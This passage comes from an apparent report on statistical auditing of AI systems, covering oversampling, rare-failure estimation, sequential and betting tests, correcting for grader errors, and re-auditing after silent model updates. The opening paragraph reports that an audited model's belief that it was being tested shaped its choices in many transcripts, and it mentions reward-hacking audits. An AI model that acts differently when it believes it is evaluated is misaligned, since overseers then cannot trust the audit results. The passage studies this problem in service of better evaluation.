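Evaluation awareness adds further doubt about audit results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in the model's internals that a belief in being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse. In one set of audits for reward hacking, Anthropic gave the investigator real system prompts, tools and code. The audit transcripts then won 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6%, while the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This is mildly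 reassuring about those audits, but it does not show that awareness is harmless in others.

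## Directing effort toward likely failures, and deciding when to stop

An auditor who searches where failures are likely will find more of them, but the share of failures in that search will be much higher than the failure rate in real use. An auditor who stops as soon as the results look right will reach wrong conclusions more often than planned. Both practices save effort, and an auditor can keep using them by recording the chance of drawing each query in the first case and using a test designed for early stopping in the second.

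### Oversampling a risky group

Suppose a keyword filter flags the 2% of the health chatbot's conversations that mention possible signs of a heart attack or stroke. Of the 100 missed emergencies a month, 90 are among these 20,000 conversations and ten are among the other 980,000. The auditor can grade 3,000 conversations. A random sample of that size has only a 26% chance of including at least one missed emergency. If the auditor instead draws 1,500 at random from each group, the sample should include about seven, and almost certainly all of them will be from the flagged group.

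Seven failures in 3,000 is 0.23%, which is 23 times the true rate. To correct this, the auditor estimates each group's rate separately and weights it by the group's share of real use:

overall rate = share₁ × rate₁ + share₂ × rate₂

This is a way of counting all the failures, since each group contributes its size times its rate. Here it gives 0.02 × 7/1,500 + 0.98 × 0/1,500, or 0.0093%, close to the true 0.01%. The estimate is right on average however the auditor divides the sample between the two groups, as long as the draws within each group are random and neither group is left out.

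The division does affect precision. The variance of the estimate is the sum, over the groups, of

share² × rate × (1 − rate) / number graded

For a fixed total, this is smallest when the number graded in each group is proportional to share × √[rate × (1 − rate)]. This rule, called Neyman allocation, assigns 30% of the sample to the flagged group in this example. The table shows how large a random sample would have to be to give the same precision, assuming missing warnings are equally common in both groups.

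| Flagged conversations graded | Others graded | Equivalent random sample for missed emergencies | Equivalent random sample for missing warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 900 | 2,100 | 15,000 | 2,180 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 12,900 | 1,560 |
| 2,900 | 100 | 1,010 | 104 |

A sample that favors one failure is worse for measuring failures unrelated to the filter. Drawing nearly the whole sample from the flagged group is worse even for measuring missed emergencies, because the few that occur outside that group become very hard to estimate.

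Oversampling also does little to help an auditor show that the system is safe. If 1,500 unflagged conversations contain no failures, then by the rule of three the failure rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.2%, and the overall rate could be more than 20 times the estimate. Ruling out an overall rate above one in 10,000 would take about 29,400 unflagged conversations with no failures, almost as many conversations as the auditor would need without the filter. And if one of the 1,500 did contain a missed emergency, it would add 0.065 percentage points to the estimate and make it about seven times too high.

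An auditor can also give every item its own chance of selection, instead of using two groups, and weight each graded item by one divided by that chance. Pinterest has done this daily for over a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model. Adding a small constant to the score keeps every item's chance above zero, which is essential because weighting can't correct for items the auditor could never have drawn. If the risk score becomes less accurate, the weights still prevent bias, but the confidence intervals may widen. Dobi and colleagues advise relying on the score only as much as needed to find enough violations,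 because very uneven weights sharply reduce precision.

The weights can be simple. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an audit of add-ons for AI agents, drew half its sample from each of two websites. One site held 64.4% of the add-ons, so each add-on sampled from it received a weight of 0.644/0.5, or 1.29, and each one from the other site received 0.71.

When auditors don't know how likely each case was to be selected, they can keep two samples separate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-term conversations with chatbots, calculates rates only from a sample drawn without regard to whether a message requires the model to remember earlier ones. That sample contains just 40 messages that require memory, so a second sample adds 364 more for comparing models.

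### Letting another model choose what to grade

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the audit is supposed to measure. Active testing replaces them with predictions from a second model, called a surrogate, and concentrates grading on cases where the surrogate predicts errors or uncertainty.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used small language models to choose which examples to label when testing larger ones. They weighted the results to correct for some examples being more likely to be chosen, and typically reduced the error of their estimates by 25–50%. The method did worse than random sampling in one case, where the dataset contained many incorrect labels. They also provided a way to estimate the error from a single run, which auditors need because they normally run a test only once. The 95% intervals from this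 method contained the true error 88% of the time.

Those tasks asked the model to classify text. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the same weights to models that write full answers, but the method was no better than random sampling. The surrogate was sometimes confident about questions on which the tested model was not, and the few of these that were sampled received enormous weights. The researchers instead had the surrogate answer each question ten times, sorted the questions into five groups by how much those answers differed, and divided the budget between the groups. Every question in a group has the same chance of selection, so a single bad prediction distorts the estimate less.

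This saved 22.9% of the grading on average. On one benchmark, 144 graded answers were as informative as 200 random ones. The method needs a surrogate that takes little compute and has difficulty with the same questions, and Liu and colleagues tested it only where software could check the answers. Better predictions of the failure rates might not help much, because on one benchmark the best possible division of grading among the same five groups was only slightly more precise. The gain for missed emergencies is larger because nearly all of them fall into 2% of the conversations, whereas benchmark errors are common and spread out.

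### Failures too rare to sample directly

Sometimes nobody knows which queries are risky, but failures come in degrees. An auditor can then approach the worst ones in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this with a method called RareTrap. They tested it mainly on answers that run on far too long, which waste computing power:

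1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from a fixed source and measure the length of each answer.
2. Set a threshold that the longest 10% of the answers reach.
3. Make small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes whose answers still reach the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until many answers reach the target length, then multiply the shares together.

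For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the target was 20,000. About 33.5% of the prompts in the last stage reached the target, so the estimated rate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 answers, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one answer that long.

The probability depends on where the prompts come from. RareTrap uses a surrogate model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, which are unlike anything a user would write. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. One Nemotron model exceeded the target length on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on 0.93% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that these probabilities are for comparing models on a common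 set of prompts and do not estimate rates in deployment. The estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, but these did not include the rarest ones.

An auditor of the health chatbot could use real messages as the starting prompts and rank answers by how long they tell a user with chest pain to wait. The method would not work for a failure that shows no partial signs, because the auditor would have nothing to select in the first stages.

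When retraining has made a failure rare, a developer can estimate its rate by first making it common. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare the model's token probabilities before and after retraining, then push the model in the opposite direction until it fails often. They grade about 1,000 answers from this altered model and use the token probabilities of the failed ones to work out how quickly the failure rate falls as the model moves back toward its retrained state. For example, if 10% of the altered model's answers fail and each step toward the retrained state divides the rate by ten, the rate after four steps is one in 100,000.

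Pernice and Aranguri had already extended a line in this way, but they graded answers at several points to find its slope. ALE needs only one graded batch, and a scan of ungraded answers determines how far to push the model. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling in 37 of 41 cases, including some for failures that occurred only a few times in 100,000 answers. Importance sampling was often slightly more accurate for failures that took only one form. But for one coding task, the altered model never wrote the programs that caused the original's failures. Importance sampling gave estimates more than 60 times too low for that task, while ALE's was 31% too high. ALE's worst estimate in any test was about eight times too low. All the tests used one small model writing short pieces of code, and ALE requires the token probabilities of both versions, which most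 outside auditors cannot get.

A model that an auditor has pushed into failing may fail differently from the original. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured this by collecting one billion answers from a small Qwen model and labeling those that contained behaviors such as profanity or switching to Chinese. This gave them genuine examples of behaviors as rare as one in 100,000 answers. They then tested whether methods that use less compute could produce similar examples on 21 tasks.

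No method was both accurate and light on compute. Instructing the model to show the behavior took little compute, but the results were quite unlike the genuine examples. Training on genuine examples worked better, but it took about a million runs of the model to match the low-compute methods. When the model swore naturally while defining "get sandbagged", it gave an ordinary definition containing a swear word. Altering its activations to encourage profanity produced near-gibberish. A developer who studies only induced failures may therefore fix the wrong thing. The benchmark's answers are at most 50 tokens long, but the low-compute methods were also inaccurate on two larger models and on two more complicated behaviors.

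### Stopping early without extra errors

With a tolerable failure rate of 1%, an auditor who accepts a system only if it has no failures in 299 queries has a 5% risk of wrongly accepting it. If the auditor responds to a failed test by extending the sample to 473 queries and allowing one failure, then to 628 and allowing two, the risk rises to about 9.3%. An auditor who kept extending the sample this way would eventually accept every system that fails at exactly the tolerable rate.

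In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that lets an auditor decide after every result whether to stop. The auditor chooses two failure rates, one acceptable and one unacceptable, and keeps a running ratio of the results' probability under the unacceptable rate to their probability under the acceptable one. If the acceptable rate is 0.2% and the unacceptable rate is 1%, each clean conversation multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.002, or 5. For a 5% risk of rejecting an acceptable system and a 5% risk of accepting an unacceptable one, the auditor rejects the system when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

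If no failures occur, the auditor can accept the chatbot after 366 conversations. Each failure adds about 200 to that number. Two failures in the first 36 conversations are enough to reject the chatbot. A fixed sample with the same two risks would need 913 conversations and allow four failures. For a chatbot that fails 0.2% of the time, Wald's test needs fewer than 600 conversations on average, although an unlucky run could exceed 913.

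Wald's test suits a random sample from real use. It doesn't apply when an auditor notices something odd and switches to a different kind of query, because the results no longer come from one population with one failure rate.

### Betting against the system

A newer family of tests lets auditors use earlier results both to direct effort toward likely failures and to decide when to stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes such a test as a bet against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence that it is false. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that winnings from successive bets can be multiplied even when the decision to continue depends on earlier results, which is not true of ordinary p-values.

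Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply this to audits in which the auditor chooses each query after seeing the last result. They test two hypotheses:

- The "model's null" is that the system performs acceptably in every group of queries above a certain size. If the auditor wins enough by betting against it, the system has failed the audit.
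- The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search will settle on a group where the system performs badly within a set budget of queries. If the auditor wins enough by betting against this one, the system has passed.

Suppose the health chatbot must give a complete answer at least 80% of the time in every group that makes up 5% of its use. The auditor suspects that it does much worse when users mention several illnesses, and bets that only half of those answers are complete. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. Each incomplete answer multiplies this wealth by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each complete answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

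| Conversation | Answer | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incomplete | 2.50 |
| 2 | Complete | 1.56 |
| 3 | Incomplete | 3.91 |
| 4 | Incomplete | 9.77 |
| 5 | Complete | 6.10 |
| 6 | Incomplete | 15.26 |
| 7 | Incomplete | 38.15 |

If exactly 80% of answers in the group were complete, the average multiplier would be 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the auditor could not expect to gain, and the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 would be at most 1/20. In general, for an error risk of α, the auditor stops when the wealth reaches 1/α. Here the wealth reaches 20 at the seventh conversation, and the auditor can report that the chatbot has failed. The result would still hold if the auditor had switched to another group partway through or had planned to stop at a set time.

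*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that a bet of this kind is Wald's test without the lower limit for acceptance. The added flexibility weakens the evidence. A final wealth of 38 limits the error risk to 1/38, or 2.6%, whereas an auditor who had fixed the sample size at seven in advance could report 0.5% for the same answers.

The size of the bets also has to suit the failure. If the standard were 99% safe answers to people with roundabout signs of a heart attack, and the true figure were 95%, an auditor who bet on 95% from the start would need about 90 conversations on average to detect the shortfall. That group makes up only 0.2% of real use, so the auditor would have to set the minimum group size at or below that figure.

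Early mistakes are hard to recover from. Ten complete answers from the wrong group would reduce the wealth in the example to 0.009, which would then have to grow more than 2,000-fold to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the initial stake among bets that start at different times and by adjusting the predicted failure rate as results come in. Of their methods, this combination worked best for an auditor that had to learn where the failures were.

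### What it takes to pass

A valid test cannot usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used the whole search budget. Suppose the budget is 40 queries and the auditor has found no bad group after 30. The system may have no bad groups, or it may have one that the auditor would find on query 35, and the results so far would be the same in either case. Zhou and colleagues prove that any valid test is therefore no more likely to pass a system early when the system should pass than to pass one by mistake.

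Once the budget is used up, the auditor can start betting that the answers are good. If the auditor bets that 95% of answers are complete, against a standard of 80%, each complete answer multiplies the wealth by 1.19, so 18 in a row are enough to pass. With a budget of 40 conversations, a pass would take nearly 60 in total. The paper suggests larger budgets when the risks are high or the bad groups may be small.

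A pass means only that this auditor's search did not find a bad group. It would show that the whole system is robust only if the search were certain to find a bad group eventually, if one existed, and the budget were large enough for it to do so. In experiments, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems with a serious weakness because they had little chance of finding it. The mathematics was correct, but a company that advertised such a pass as proof of safety would be misleading its customers.

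For those experiments, Zhou and colleagues took 448 difficult science questions and simulated a model that did worse in chemistry, particularly at higher levels. An auditor that already knew which questions were affected could reach a verdict after 15–25 observations, while auditors that had to learn this needed more. When the simulated model had no weakness, no method wrongly reported one, but the better auditors took longer to pass it because they were better at finding its least accurate answers.

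The researchers also audited a real system that uses a language model to extract 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, above the 83% that the researchers required. But agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category, so the system would have passed an audit of its average despite doing badly on some categories. The adaptive auditor, which was not given the categories, concentrated on the weak ones and detected the problem more often than the fixed plans that had no prior information. Each category made up only 3.6% of the comparisons and the minimum group size was 5%, so a single bad category would have been too small to count.

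These guarantees assume that the auditor draws at random from real queries within each chosen group. If the auditor or a language model writes the queries, the result applies only to queries written that way. Winning the bet also doesn't show how often the system fails on a group, so the auditor needs a new random sample from the group to estimate that.

### Patterns that appear by chance

Auditors also go wrong when they look for patterns in results they already have. Suppose an audit of 300 random conversations finds six missing warnings, all in conversations with women, who make up half the sample. For any characteristic that divides the sample in half, all six failures would fall on one side by chance about 3% of the time. An auditor who checks 40 such characteristics should therefore expect to find about one pattern like this even if none of them is related to the failures.

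*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check called JANUS. The auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the queries before looking at the errors, and splits the results into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, the auditor calculates the difference in error rate between queries with and without it. The auditor also shuffles the yes and no labels at random to create "decoys", fake properties that show how large a difference chance can produce.

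The auditor then picks the lowest threshold at which an estimated 10% or less of the passing properties passed by chance. Suppose six of ten real properties pass a threshold, along with ten of 200 decoys. The decoys pass 5% of the time, so about 0.5 of the ten real properties should pass by chance. That is about 8% of the six that passed, which is under the 10% limit, so all six go on to the holdout set. There, each difference must point the same way as before and be at least ten percentage points.

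In a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 looked up codes in tables, JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five were versions of one weakness that the researchers had built into the test. The model made errors on 65% of questions that required three lookups and 7.5% of those that required one. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed nothing, although a program that searches for weak spots had found groups with error rates as high as 93%. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, a property showed a 36-point difference in the discovery set but only a five-point difference in the holdout set.

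The decoys may not be necessary. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, selected the same six patterns as JANUS and, like JANUS, none on the benchmarks. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of simulated audits of one benchmark, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to 3.7%. The researchers give no formal guarantee about the share of false findings.

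JANUS also missed most moderate differences. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160, it confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it in about 80% of simulations. Its failure to find patterns on the public benchmarks therefore doesn't rule out weaknesses that a developer would want to fix. Even an auditor who tests only one property needs about 385 queries with the property and 385 without it to detect a rise in the error rate from 40% to 50%. An auditor who suspects a difference of that size should draw new queries of both kinds, because further analysis of the old results is unlikely to settle the question.

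## Allowing for the grader's mistakes

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the grader is right. Two numbers measure its accuracy: sensitivity, the share of failures it flags, and specificity, the share of good answers it passes. Both depend on the kind of failure and on what the grader can see, such as the model's reasoning.

When failures are rare, specificity matters far more, because almost every answer is good and could be wrongly flagged. Suppose 0.1% of the health chatbot's answers contain a certain failure, and a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 answers, it would produce these results:

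| | Failures | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The grader flags about 1.1% of answers, which is 11 times the true failure rate, and only 8% of the flagged answers are real failures. Lowering its sensitivity to 50% would barely change the number of flags, but raising its specificity to 99.9% would cut them from 1,089 to about 190.

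With the same grader, a faultless chatbot would pass an audit that allows no failures in 299 answers only 5% of the time, because the grader would nearly always flag at least one good answer. Missed failures are much easier to allow for. If the grader catches 90% of failures, the auditor needs 332 answers instead of 299.

### Correcting the flagged rate

An auditor who knows both numbers can work back to the true failure rate, r. The grader correctly flags a share of answers equal to sensitivity × r and wrongly flags another (1 − specificity) × (1 − r), so

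flagged rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders, with confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. They treat a correct answer as the positive result, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity in an audit of failures.

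That uncertainty can be larger than the estimate. Suppose people check 1,000 good answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten. The margin of error on its specificity is about 0.6 percentage points, which makes the margin on the failure rate about 0.7 points, seven times the rate. Assuming a specificity of 99.1% instead of 99% would double the estimated failure rate, and assuming 98.9% would make it negative. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 points would take about 38,000 good answers. People who read that many random answers could count the failures directly, and their count would be more than three times as precise as the corrected estimate.

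Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the auditor uses the average difference between their grades and the model's to correct the flagged rate for all the answers. A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

estimate = people's failure rate + λ × (flagged rate in all answers − flagged rate in people's sample)

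This is ordinary PPI when λ is 1, and it does not use the model grader when λ is 0. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is more precise than the correction formula in large samples. The table uses their variance formulas to show how many answers people would have to grade, alongside the example grader, to match the precision of 1,000 answers graded by people alone. It assumes that the example grader can grade an unlimited number of answers.

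| Method | Failure in 2% of answers | Failure in 0.1% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correction formula | 740 | 12,600 |
| PPI | 600 | 10,000 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 430 | 930 |

Using the model grader cuts the human work by more than half for the more common failure. For the rare one, even PPI++ cuts it by only 7%, and the other two methods are much worse than ignoring the grader. The benefit also depends on the difficulty of the task. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven model graders would have improved on human grading alone for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. But GPT-4.1-mini would have improved on it for another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

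An acceptance test must also allow for the grader's mistakes. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the tolerable failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate. With the example grader, a tolerable failure rate of 1% becomes a limit of 1.89%. The auditor must then lower this limit to allow for uncertainty about the grader. If people have checked the grader on 1,000 good answers and 100 failures, the limit falls to about 1.4%, and a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass roughly 80% of the time. If people instead read 1,000 random answers themselves and allowed four failures, that chatbot would pass more than 99% of the time. Both tests carry a 5% risk of accepting a bad chatbot.

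The correction formula has one advantage over PPI. It remains valid if the failure rate changes between the sample that people graded and the answers under audit, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This would let an auditor measure both rates once and reuse them for other models.

A grader's error rates often differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected grades from Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++, which used a separate human-graded sample for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

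The cause was a grader that could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for Gemma, versus 1.38 for Qwen. A total of 1 is no better than guessing. The correction divides by the total minus 1, which magnifies small errors when the total is close to 1. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for each model, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion if the rates are high or differ between models.

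### False positives over many answers

A grader's mistakes build up when an auditor counts a query as failing if the grader flags any of its answers. If the grader wrongly flags a share f of good answers, independently each time, the chance that it flags at least one of k answers to a query with only good answers is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If f is 0.1%, the auditor would count about 14% of such queries as failing after 150 answers each.

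Broadwater and Broadwater counted queries this way when they found that 214 of Gemma's 5,610 apparently clean queries failed at least once in 150 answers. A grader that wrongly flagged one good answer in 3,900 could produce all 214, and a check of 200 answers cannot rule out an error rate that low. The failures tended to occur on queries similar to others that had failed, which random grading mistakes would not explain, but a grader may make more mistakes on some topics than others.

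The problem is worse with 10,000 answers per query, as in the study by Angell and colleagues. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 7,400 good answers would mark 74% of faultless queries as failing, the same share they reported for Llama 3.1 8B. Mistakes at that rate probably don't explain the result, because they should also have affected Olmo 3 7B, which failed on only 17.9% of queries. Still, neither study's count of failing queries is reliable unless someone checks the flagged answers.

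Requiring two flags per query would reduce the chance of a false alarm in 150 answers from 14% to 1%, but it would miss many real failures. A query that fails 1% of the time has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150 answers, but only a 44% chance of failing at least twice. It is better to have a person read the flagged answers, starting with queries that have only one flag.

The longer auditors search for something rare, the more likely it is that the first case flagged is a mistake. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experts recheck mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had passed. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems where two attempts had produced both a pass and a fail, but 49% where it had taken five to eight attempts. The experiment concerned apparent successes, but the same reasoning applies to apparent failures. Two model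 graders that rechecked the second group rejected only 24% and 13%, so using another model to confirm the results would have left many errors in place.

### Having people check the flags and a sample of the rest

Two-stage grading uses people where they are most useful:

1. A model grades every answer.
2. People check all the flagged answers, or a random sample if there are too many.
3. People also check a random sample of the unflagged answers, mixed in with the others so that they don't know which ones the model flagged.
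4. The auditor scales up the failures found in each group to the size of the group, then adds them together.

In the example, people would read all 1,089 flagged answers and confirm 90 failures. If they had time to read only 300, they would expect to confirm about 25, and from that they would estimate roughly 60 to 130 failures among all the flagged answers.

Checking the flags removes false positives but doesn't reveal the failures the grader missed. Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias". *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a scan for cancer. Of 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught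 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Applying the same cancer rates to all 500 patients gives about 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

The size of the second sample depends on how many missed failures the auditor could accept. By the rule of three, if people read n unflagged answers and find no failures, the upper bound on the number missed is about 3 × (number unflagged) / n. To show that the grader missed no more than 30 failures in the example, people would have to read about 9,900 of the 98,911 unflagged answers and find none. That many answers would probably include at least one of the ten failures that the grader actually missed, so the auditor should plan for a larger sample.

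Estimating sensitivity is harder still, because the auditor has to find several failures that the grader missed. With a sample of 3,000 unflagged answers, finding no failures would give an estimated sensitivity of 100%, finding one would give 73%, and finding two would give 58%. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction, although a single missed case would have reduced the estimate to 70%. For a failure as rare as the one in the example, an auditor would have to read half of the unflagged answers to expect to find five misses.

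Auditors can test the grader on failures collected elsewhere, though these may be more obvious than the ones it misses in real use. They can also set the grader to flag more readily. This lowers its specificity, but people will remove the false flags anyway, so the only drawback is the extra time they spend.

Lawyers face the same problem when software searches for documents they must give the other side. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 rejected documents can estimate the share of relevant ones to within two percentage points, and this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". That margin is far too wide for rare failures. In a court decision published by FindLaw, a sample of 2,397 contained two relevant documents, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%.

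*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) used a version of two-stage grading on 124,757 conversations between programmers. A small language model labeled each conversation as toxic or not, and a second program selected 1,874 labels that were likely to be wrong. Reviewing these took about 16 hours and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. The researchers then checked 5,000 of the remaining conversations. Of the 4,800 that the model had labeled non-toxic, four were toxic.

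Rahman and colleagues estimate that 99.9% of the final labels are correct, but this figure is high mainly because toxic conversations are rare. An error rate of four in 4,800 implies that about 100 toxic conversations are still mislabeled, with a plausible range of about 30 to 260, compared with 946 that the study labeled toxic.

The human graders make mistakes too. If the people checking the example's 999 false flags wrongly confirmed one in 20, they would add 50 nonexistent failures to the 90 real ones. Graders who agree on easy cases can still disagree on harder ones. Rahman and colleagues measured agreement between their two reviewers with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for a sample of ordinary conversations but 0.78 for those selected for review. The reviewers also saw the model's label and explanation for the selected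 conversations, which may have influenced them. For the health chatbot, two doctors should independently grade every answer that could count as a missed emergency, and a third should settle disagreements.

### Graders with the same blind spots

Adding model graders helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine was only as informative as about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Using a different kind of model may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the two kinds of grader it compares were also wrong in the same places.

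Disagreement between models is therefore a poor guide to which conversations people should check. On 898 conversations with known labels, Rahman and colleagues flagged those where a second language model disagreed with the first. This caught only 5% of the first model's errors, while the program they eventually used caught 69%.

The most serious grading mistakes in an audit come from a mistaken belief that the grader shares with the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had each of several models grade the others, using its own answers as the answer key. Graders passed wrong answers that matched their own, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves. The paper recommends using known answers to check the error rates for each pair of model and grader.

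Some graders also favor answers from their own model family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude graders tended to give higher scores to other models in their family, but Llama and Mistral graders did not. Higher scores may reflect better answers rather than favoritism, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each grader's scores with a separate measure of quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

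Auditors should therefore avoid using a grader from the same family as the model under audit, but using a different family doesn't guarantee accurate grading. In Fiedler's biology test, both a newer Gemma model and Mistral Large were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than at grading Qwen's.

If the health chatbot attributes a heavy left arm to a probable muscle strain, a model grader may make the same mistake and pass every missed emergency. Only people who read unflagged answers could then find the error, and a random sample would rarely contain a case. The auditor can draw more of that sample from risky conversations, as long as each conversation's chance of selection is known. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) did this when checking software that removes racial information from documents, and used the known chances to weight the human grades. For the health chatbot,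 a keyword filter could pick out the 2% of conversations that contain 90 of the 100 missed emergencies each month. A doctor who read 1,500 of these would expect to find about seven, whereas 1,500 conversations drawn at random would have a 14% chance of including at least one.

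## Auditing again when the system changes

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor queried it. Four kinds of change can make the result out of date:

- The provider replaces or retires the model.
- Someone changes what surrounds the model, such as the system prompt or the safety filters.
- The service starts sending some requests to a different model.
- People start using the system differently.

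A shift in use can change the failure rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose again that a keyword filter flags 2% of the health chatbot's conversations, and that these contain 90 of the 100 emergencies the chatbot misses each month. If the flagged share doubled, the chatbot would miss about 190 emergencies a month. An auditor who had recorded separate failure rates for flagged and unflagged conversations could update the estimate just by counting flags, as long as neither rate had changed.

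Changes to the model are harder to allow for. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools, and each result counts for up to a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether results last that long. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, GPT-4.1, had the same name and received identical prompts, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four fifths as large. Every model tested, old or new, showed this preference, so the general finding outlasted the measurements. The cause of the change in GPT-4.1 is uncertain, partly because the 2025 test did not record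 which version the service reported using.

Auditors often get little warning of changes. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice, in documents they could edit at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model in use was the one described in the safety report. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over nineteen months.

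Abraham and Bucknall propose a different response to each of three kinds of change. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in answers would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter would require disclosure. Until providers have to report such changes, auditors need their own ways to detect them.

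### Testing whether behavior has shifted

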